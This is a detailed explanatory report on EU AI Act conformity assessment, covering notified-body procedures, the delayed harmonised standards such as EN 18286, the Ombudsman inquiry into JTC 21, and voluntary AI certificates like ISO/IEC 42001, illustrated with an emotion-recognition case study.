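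The notified-body procedure in Annex VII largely mirrors module H1 of the general framework. The provider applies to a notified body, which audits the quality management system and then examines the technical documentation. The body has access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for further evidence, run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years, during which the body carries out periodic audits.

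The provider of a biometric system may choose between the two procedures, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. *Article 43 conformity assessment*, an online copy of the original article, lists four cases in which the provider loses that choice and must use Annex VII:

- harmonised standards do not exist and common specifications are not available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
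- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty covers only the restricted part.

The stadium system falls under the first case while JTC 21 is still working on the standards. If the standards are still unfinished on 2 December 2027, the system's provider will need a notified body, however good the provider's own evidence is. The notified body will have no harmonised standard to work from either. If no notified body has the right designation in time, the provider will have no lawful way to put a new system on the market.

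Once the standards are available, a provider that applies them in full can go back to internal control. Face identification systems will therefore get more outside scrutiny during the delay than after it.

Another authority is involved in two situations. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This could cover a large part of the market, since the police are an obvious customer for such systems. If a provider builds the system on its own general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment. The Office will entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

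### AI in products under Section A

For high-risk AI in products under Section A, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures law by law and found that many differ fundamentally from Annex VII. For products assessed under modules B and C, the original AI Act required an examination of the AI documentation but no audit of the provider's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues consider such an assessment inconclusive for software that may change or degrade in use, because so much depends on how the provider handles those changes.

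The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have reversed the problem by adding the audit but removing the examination of the documentation. Under module H, nobody would then have had to test the AI system itself. "Gaps in Regulation and Standards for Certifying the Safety of AI Systems in Europe", which was reviewed before the final text was adopted, warned that both checks are necessary. The final Article 43(3) is stricter than either earlier version because it requires both, along with the periodic audits from Annex VII.

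Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a notified body must assess the product.

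To reduce some of the duplication, the amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that the corresponding AI requirements can be limited. This matters most for medical devices, which remain subject to both sets of rules.

### Declaration, marking, registration and monitoring

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. It then affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software sold online. The stadium system's marking includes the notified body's number if a notified body did the assessment, while the ranking tool's marking has no number.

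The provider registers itself and its Annex III system in the EU database before sale. The public can read most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product does not have to be registered.

Article 72 then requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the first providers need it. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the ranking tool illegally discriminates against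 women, its provider may have to report this even though nobody is physically injured.

A system must go through conformity assessment again after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that wants to retrain the ranking tool every month can therefore describe the retraining and its limits beforehand, and updates within those limits need no new assessment. This resembles what Bisconti and Galisai want from the standards. But the definition does not specify how precise the description has to be, and an assessor would learn almost nothing from a plan to "retrain on new data".

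### The new dates and the systems already on sale

The amendment postponed the Act's classification rules, requirements and provider duties until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedure. That article has applied since 2 August 2026, although no provider has to use the procedure yet.

A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could launch its ranking tool for private employers in November 2027 and sell it indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as it makes no such change. Few software companies could go long without one, but the rule rewards those that launch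 early and delay improvements.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

To become a notified body, an assessor applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it is competent to assess, and usually attaches an accreditation certificate. The authority checks the assessor's independence, procedures and staff expertise, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included a certificate and two months if it relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, the assessor may start work, and the Commission gives it a number and lists it in NANDO, the public database of notified bodies.

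Accreditation makes this procedure faster but does not replace it. For Annex VII, the association of European accreditation bodies prefers accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues agree because the Annex VII procedure covers the system's technical documentation as well as the company's management system.

A designation covers only certain types of AI system. The amendment added Annex XIV, which describes them with three families of codes.

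| Family | What the codes describe | Number of codes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | 11 | AIP 0111, AI under the Medical Devices Regulation |
| AIB | The kind of biometric system | 3 | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification |
| AIH | The underlying technology | 8 | AIH 0204, machine learning on images and video |

An assessor for the stadium system would need both AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. A body that knows only expert systems (AIH 0101) would not be competent to assess it, even after years of assessing biometric products. Agentic AI shares a single code, AIH 0401, with other emerging technologies. The ranking tool needs no code from the first two families because no notified body assesses it.

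The amendment also lets a body designated under more than one Section A law apply only once under the AI Act, and the result counts for all of those laws. It lets the body combine its AI Act application with one under a product law and go through a unified assessment, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. The value of this second option therefore depends on changes to the product laws.

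### Accredited, but not necessarily notified

In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three types of system that now have AIB codes. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) describes the company as the first accredited certification body for such systems under the AI Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types.

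These announcements are evidence of two accreditations, but not of any notification. DEKRA describes itself as "now authorized" to conduct the assessments, and BSI offers "accredited CE certification" on its customer page, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*. A buyer could easily take either phrase to mean that the company is already a notified body, but only an entry in NANDO under the AI Act, with the right codes, would show that. TÜV SÜD, another large testing company, described the procedures for designating notified bodies as "still ongoing" in an undated notice.

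The national authorities that have to make these designations are also late. The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator. Germany planned to keep its existing notifying authorities for product laws and give them the same task under the AI Act, with the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for radio equipment. Germany's upper house has since cleared the law implementing the Act. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, welcomes the law's plan to concentrate market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur and calls for capable authorities to be built up quickly. Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 made the digital agency AgID responsible for notification and the cybersecurity agency ACN for supervision. Spain has a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, which has published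 a guide to conformity assessment.

For products, the amendment reduces the effect of delays in setting up national authorities. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the authority that designates notified bodies under a product law also handles their combined applications under the AI Act. This default does not apply to the stadium system, because no product law covers it.

There may also be too few assessors, even where an authority has been named. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned the Commission that a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Team-NB's members have an interest in making designation fast and simple, but they have also been through a similar process under the medical device regulations.

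### The 18-month window for existing bodies

To avoid a bottleneck, the amendment lets bodies already notified under a Section A law assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law before they are designated under the AI Act. Their existing notification must have covered the AI Act's rules on independence, competence and staff. The staff rules could be an obstacle, because the Act expects staff to know the relevant AI systems and data, and an older notification may not have covered that.

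It is unclear how long this power lasts. The preamble gives existing bodies 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. But the amended Article 43(3) sets no end date and only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The requirements for AI in products start to apply about six months later, on 2 August 2028.

If the preamble is right, the power will expire before any manufacturer has to use it, so it would help only those that want an early assessment. From August 2028, every body assessing high-risk AI in products would need its own AI Act designation, and one that applied at the last moment would have about six months to get it. If it was not designated in time, its clients would have to wait or find another body to assess a new product with high-risk AI, even if their usual body had been certifying the rest of that product for decades.

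The other reading is that a body that applied in time keeps its power until the authority decides. The wording of Article 43(3) supports this, since a deadline for applying would make little sense if the applicant lost its power that same day. A preamble can help interpret an article but cannot override it. However, Annex XIV reserves these assessments for bodies designated under the AI Act, which gives a competitor or a cautious authority grounds to challenge a certificate from a body still awaiting a decision.

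A manufacturer planning to launch a product in late 2028 should therefore ask its notified body when the body intends to apply for designation, because the dispute would be irrelevant if the body were designated by 2 August 2028.

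## Why the AI Act's technical standards are late

Much of the uncertainty about assessment under the AI Act comes from missing standards. The Commission requested them in 2023. By late October 2026 it had cited one in the Official Journal, EN 18286 on quality management systems. The standards on risk management, data, accuracy and other subjects were still drafts.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, therefore had 23 months for work that takes six years on average across all fields. The EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were writing standards for requirements that could still change. They then had only nine months left before the deadline.

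The drafts still had basic problems two months before the deadline. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all of the drafts in February 2025. They found problems that take far longer to fix than unclear wording: the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

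CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline of the Act, the Commission replaced its request in June 2025 with one based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline too.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before public enquiry, where national standards bodies and other interested parties can respond. If the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They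 would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

EN 18286 was further along than the others and seems to have had a formal vote anyway. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Parliament's timeline gives October, the month of citation, as the month of publication. A provider that followed EN 18286 in August was using a published harmonised standard, but it had no presumption of conformity because the standard had not yet been cited. The Commission first had to check that the standard matched the Act, which took about three months, and it could have refused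 to cite it.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk AI systems in any sector and covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The October 2025 draft, which went to public enquiry, defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, whereas the general standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a tool for ranking job applicants would be poor quality if it illegally discriminated against older applicants, even if recruiters liked it.

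Under the draft, a provider works out which legal requirements apply and which of its AI systems the quality management system covers. It then writes a compliance strategy and chooses and documents how it will meet each essential requirement, such as human oversight or accuracy. It can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own approach from a detailed risk assessment.

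The draft also covers management responsibilities, staff competence, design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. Companies can add these requirements to an existing quality management system instead of building a second one. For example, a medical device maker can add them to the system it already runs under ISO 13485.

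The presumption of conformity mainly concerns Article 17, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* highlights. The legal basis for this is slightly awkward because a recital in the Commission's June 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17 and treats it as a provision for which a standard can give the presumption, so an authority is unlikely to object. Providers can check the exact coverage in Annex ZA, which links the standard to the Act's provisions.

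Like any standard for management systems, EN 18286 provides no evidence that the product itself is good enough. It helps the provider of the ranking tool with one part of internal control, the check on the quality management system. The provider still has to justify its own solutions for data, accuracy and the other requirements. The provider of the stadium face identification system gains less, because it still needs a notified body if it applies only EN 18286.

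The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm, severity and fundamental rights from prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was then a working draft. If JTC 21 changes those definitions, it may have to revise EN 18286 to match.

### The drafts still under way

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal. Not all of them directly support the AI Act's requirements. The table lists the main ones that do, matched to the Act's articles by subject, and gives their latest known status as of early December 2026.

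| Subject | Article | Standard | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development; draft available since July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
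| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development; draft available since July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

In older lists of these drafts, prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, but in the Luxembourg list it covers transparency. That list includes no general draft on accuracy and robustness, but it covers only major documents, so JTC 21 has not necessarily dropped the subject. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models.

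The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when the next standards could arrive. The Slovenian edition of its enquiry draft was dated 1 January 2026, about six months before publication and nine months before citation. The Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), are dated 1 July 2026. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would publish both around January 2027 and the Commission would cite them around April. Providers of Annex III systems would have about eight months before the requirements apply, although companies said they needed twelve.

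Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but EN 18286 may have been among the easier standards, because companies have decades of experience with quality management and much less with measuring bias.

### Why the drafting takes so long

JTC 21 is large and works by consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members for a report that Euronews (2025) covered in January. CEN's members are the standards bodies of 34 countries. CEN and CENELEC evidently thought the committee's size was contributing to the delay, because they gave the most delayed drafts to a small group.

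National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, but CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, so drafting competes with the work their employers pay them for. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million a year on average and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this has to cover all their work on standards, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such organisations to contribute. It is not known how much the reliance on volunteers has delayed JTC 21.

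The Commission also assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could serve for Article 17, and concluded that its concept of risk and overall aim differed too much from the Act's. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own business. The EN 18286 draft defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. A company could manage every risk to its revenue without protecting the applicants its software wrongly rejects. The Commission's objection therefore seems justified, but it meant that JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

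Fundamental rights are difficult for standards writers, who have mostly dealt with physical safety. The European Commission (2025) conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that including them in a product safety law might look like a new challenge. Engineers can count injuries, but they have no agreed unit for measuring discrimination. The EN 18286 draft lists factors that make an interference with rights more severe, such as how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it and whether children are at risk. It does not require severity to be expressed as a number, so two competent assessors could rank the same risk differently.

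Methods for measuring technical performance are incomplete too. In July 2026 JTC 21 was still working on evaluation methods for computer vision. ISO and the IEC were working on similar methods for language processing and on performance measurement for classification and recommendation. A standard on accuracy is hard to finish while the methods it would refer to are still drafts. The Commission's criteria for citing a standard make this harder, because they call for reproducible tests and objectively verifiable results.

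The original schedule is enough to explain why the standards missed their April 2025 deadline, since it left only nine months after the law was final. It does not explain why most of them were still unfinished 18 months later. That delay probably has more to do with the difficulty of the subject than the size of the committee, because only EN 18286 was complete a year after CEN and CENELEC decided to use a small drafting group.

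### Why the accuracy standard can hardly set a threshold

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Setting a minimum, such as 99%, does not work even for a single product, although it would be the simplest standard.

If 40,000 people enter a stadium and 20 of them are banned, a system that never raises an alert is right about 39,980 people. Its accuracy is 99.95%, but it finds none of the banned visitors. The standard would need at least two figures: the share of banned visitors the system finds and the share of other visitors it wrongly flags.

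Suppose the system finds 95% of banned visitors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. At a match with 20 banned visitors, it raises 19 correct alerts and about 40 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the people it flags are not banned. At a match with 200 banned visitors, it raises 190 correct alerts and about 40 wrong ones, so about one in six of the people it flags are not banned. A guard can therefore rely on an alert far more at the second match, even though the system's error rates are the same.

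The provider can also trade one kind of error for the other. If the system demands a closer match before it raises an alert, it flags fewer innocent people but misses more banned ones. Let $p$ be the probability that a match is correct, $M$ the harm from missing a banned visitor and $W$ the harm from a wrong alert. Raising an alert does less expected harm than staying silent if

$$pM > (1-p)W \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

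If a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrong alert, the system should raise an alert whenever $p$ is above 10%, but if a wrong alert is nine times as harmful as a miss, it should do so only when $p$ is above 90%. In cancer screening, where a wrong alert usually leads to another examination and a miss can be fatal, the 10% threshold may be reasonable. That threshold would be much harder to defend for a system that sends armed police after a suspect. JTC 21 writes horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors, and no single ratio of $W$ to $M$ is right for every sector. Choosing the ratio is also partly a political decision, which a technical committee is poorly placed to make.

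A horizontal standard can still require providers to report both false positives and false negatives, test on data that resemble the conditions of use, and show results separately for different groups of people. It can also specify how to account for chance in test results. If a system finds 285 of 300 banned people in a test, the measured rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. A standard could require the provider to compare the lower end of that range with its threshold.

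Relative thresholds might also work across sectors. A standard could require, for instance, that a system make serious errors no more often than the people or software it replaces. In hiring, however, companies often do not know how many good applicants their recruiters reject, and matching a biased recruiter would be a weak requirement.

If the finished standard only prescribes a procedure, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* expects, each provider would set its own threshold. That may conflict with another of the Commission's criteria, which is that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 could reduce the problem by prescribing how a provider must derive its threshold from the risk assessment. Separate standards with thresholds for each sector, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, would give engineers the numbers they want, but committees would have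 to write those standards first.

### Whether the law should have waited

As the deadlines passed, industry groups asked the EU to postpone the high-risk requirements. LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reported in October that the late standards were adding to calls for a pause. The groups had a good argument, because a company that prepares its own evidence before the standards exist may have to redo much of it afterwards, and so lose more than a company that waits. Without the standards, biometric providers would also have to use a notified body, although most of them did not cause the delay.

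However, the Act's requirements do not legally depend on standards. The EN 18286 draft acknowledges that lawmakers write essential requirements to support conformity assessment even without harmonised standards. Delay also harms the people the law is supposed to protect. If a faulty ranking tool rejects an applicant in 2027, the applicant does not get that chance back when the requirements start to apply.

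Making the law wait for the standards would also give any company that benefits from delay less reason to agree to a text, since companies help write them. Jürgen Bering made a similar objection in the interviews by Hacker and colleagues. The problems the Commission found in the drafts do not show that anyone stalled on purpose, but the incentive to delay would exist either way.

The July 2026 amendment gave companies more time but set fixed dates, so the requirements will apply whether or not the standards are ready. This seems better than an open-ended wait, but companies could still have to comply without finished standards in December 2027. Someone will probably ask for another postponement if the main standards are still missing by the summer.

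Normally, comments from the public enquiry can change a standard before the formal vote. Under the October 2025 measures to speed up drafting, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard unchanged even if a consumer group identified a serious flaw during the enquiry. If the Commission then cited that standard, companies following the flawed version would have a presumption of conformity until a new one replaced it. The measures also favour organisations that could afford to take part from the start, because the experts chosen were already active.

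CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see every draft, the enquiry remains open to everyone, and they consulted the four EU-funded organisations about the measures. The Commission can also refuse to cite a flawed standard. These are real safeguards, but only the Commission's refusal can stop a standard that has enough support among the national bodies. The consumer group ANEC did welcome one of the committee's standards, EN 18286, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Its experts had contributed to that standard from the beginning.

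### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory objected mainly to corporate influence. Of the 143 members it counted, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. This share is much smaller than the one reported by Kilian and colleagues, who say American technology and consulting companies often have a majority.

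The Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be accurate. In the campaigners' count, companies accounted for 38% of the members and consultants for another 17%. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, industry would not have a majority in its results. Outsiders cannot tell whether a consultant is independent or working for a large technology company, and the committee's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

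Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, one of the EU-funded organisations, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work. A company that pays an engineer to write drafts full-time may shape a standard more than five members who attend occasional meetings.

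The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because standards need technical expertise and companies are their main users. This is a good reason to have many engineers on the committee. It is less convincing for questions such as how much discrimination is acceptable, because the people affected by a system have as much at stake as the company selling it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

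In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The complaint relied on rulings in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In one of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court also required the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail. The campaigners argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

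The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the rulings on public access do not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's reading of the case law is defensible, but it gives the public full access only once the text is final. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether people have a right to see drafting documents (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

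The Commission's view of its role changed during the dispute. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards organisations produced them. By February 2026 it accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, though it still considered the technical content a matter for those organisations. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They explain the law to the experts but cannot vote and do not write the standards.

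Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those organisations for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

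These suggestions are not binding on CEN and CENELEC. Under their code of conduct, participants are still expected not to reveal who said what in discussions without consent. Publishing affiliations and minutes would probably delay the standards only slightly, and much less than bringing in more participants would.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline. Following these specifications gives a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any for the time being. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, which does not give a presumption of conformity. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

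Under that condition, if a standard arrives in late 2027 and the Commission rejects it, there will be hardly any time to write common specifications before the requirements apply. Starting on them earlier would be safer, at least for biometric identification, where the missing standards affect who has to assess the product. But the Commission would face the same immature measurement methods as JTC 21, and companies might delay preparing until they knew which text to follow.

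The new Standardisation Regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 also includes common specifications as a fallback when suitable standards are missing. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for the first AI standards. Its target of four years per standard would also have been too slow for them. Four years from the May 2023 request is May 2027, nine months after the original Act's requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems.

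## What voluntary AI certificates prove

A company that does not want to wait for the harmonised standards can already have its management of AI certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It can also have a testing company assess a particular AI system, or do its own assessment using a published catalogue of criteria. None of these options gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

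### A certificate for the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set policies and objectives for AI, assess the risks, put controls in place, check whether they work and correct those that don't. ISO (2023) describes it as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Organisations that develop AI and those that only use it can both adopt the standard.

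Suppose the maker of an applicant-ranking tool applies for a certificate. The auditor checks whether the company has identified age discrimination as a risk, made someone responsible for it and kept records of its tests. The standard sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness. As with other management system certificates, the company can pass even if the tool ranks older applicants too low, provided the company has a working process for handling such faults.

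The certificate also covers only the activities within its scope. The company proposes the scope, and the certifier has to ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks. A buyer should check that the scope includes the product. The certificate refers to a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company applies and is more informative than the certificate itself.

### Who may issue it

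ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), contains the rules for certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier is competent. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the requirements.

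Auditors need a university-level education, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent auditing experience. One year of AI work is not much for judging how a company validates a neural network, though the team as a whole must have expertise in the client's technical field, such as computer vision. During a transition period that lasts into 2027, team leaders can substitute three information security audits for three AI management audits.

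The certifier may not advise its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out the client's internal audits. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and recertification in the third. A company that retrains its model every month could therefore release about a dozen versions between audits.

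Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier what confidential information it cannot share, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate even if no auditor has seen its code or training data.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling, and the company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. Under the general rules, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

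Several certifiers are accredited for this work. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), both the British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited BSI. The American body ANAB accredited DEKRA's US arm (2025) and the Frankfurt company DQS (2026). BSI and DEKRA also have the separate Dutch accreditations for biometric AI systems, so a buyer told that either company is "accredited for AI" needs to ask which accreditation that means.

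The European edition may also cause confusion. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards institute, has published the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The letters EN mean that it is a European standard, not that the Commission has cited it in support of the AI Act. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements, for which providers can now use EN 18286.

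### Fraunhofer's catalogue and an emotion recognition system

Assessors use Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, which many German companies treat as a de facto standard, to evaluate a particular AI system. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect evidence on each criterion and use it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

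In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalogue to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face and the film on the screen changes with the visitor's emotions. The original recognition software, EmoPy, was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt its neural network as a baseline they could modify. The network sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise.

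The researchers first analysed how much harm the system could do in each dimension. They rated reliability, fairness and other dimensions as medium risk, but had time to assess only the first two. They then assessed the baseline, improved the data and the network, and went through the questions on reliability and fairness again.

| | Baseline | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
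| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% (validation images) | 68.2% (test images) |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 45.6% |

Entropy measures how evenly the system spreads its confidence over the possible answers. With four emotions the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, so the baseline gave all four nearly equal weight even though its first choice was right more than half the time. The accuracy figure in the earlier documentation did not show this. Autischer and colleagues conclude that technical testing can find problems that a document review misses.

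Part of the 14-point accuracy gain in the table may be due to easier pictures, because the two figures come from different sets of images. Higher confidence is also not an improvement in itself. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the new system is overconfident by about ten percentage points, because it is right only 68.2% of the time. The baseline was underconfident, perhaps partly because its training rewarded the relative sizes of its outputs and not their absolute size. A calibration check, which tests whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, would have been more useful.

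The catalogue's questions on fairness revealed that the original data had no information on age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have tested for bias. To make testing possible, the researchers used software to estimate these attributes from the faces, but errors in the estimates carry over into the results. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people and 62% for African Americans, a gap of 7.85 percentage points that the researchers considered acceptable.

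The result for people aged 70 or over is harder to accept because it is far below the 60% minimum that the researchers applied to the system as a whole. They did not correct it because they could not find more training images and elderly people are not the installation's main audience, though they say the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. They still concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. An independent assessor might have disagreed, and the researchers acknowledge that self-assessment is not the same as third-party certification.

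### Where emotion recognition is legal

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is high-risk under Annex III. A model can therefore be high-risk in a gallery but illegal in a classroom, even if it is equally accurate in both. A certificate for the model cannot show which rule applies, because that depends on where the customer uses it.

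Even for the gallery, the provider could not replace the legal procedure with this kind of self-certification. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, so an assessment under the Act requires a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications.

Autischer and colleagues identify two main gaps between their result and legal conformity. First, the harmonised standards were unfinished, and the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor a conformity assessment procedure. Second, the provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The citation of EN 18286 has since narrowed the first gap, but only for quality management.

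### A Swiss scheme with 260 ways to comply

Some voluntary schemes bring in an outside certifier and prescribe technical tests. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe one they developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They derived its objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, including material from ISO, the engineering association IEEE and the aviation agency EASA. Because such documents rarely specify how to measure a model's properties, the team also evaluated 95 technical methods for doing so.

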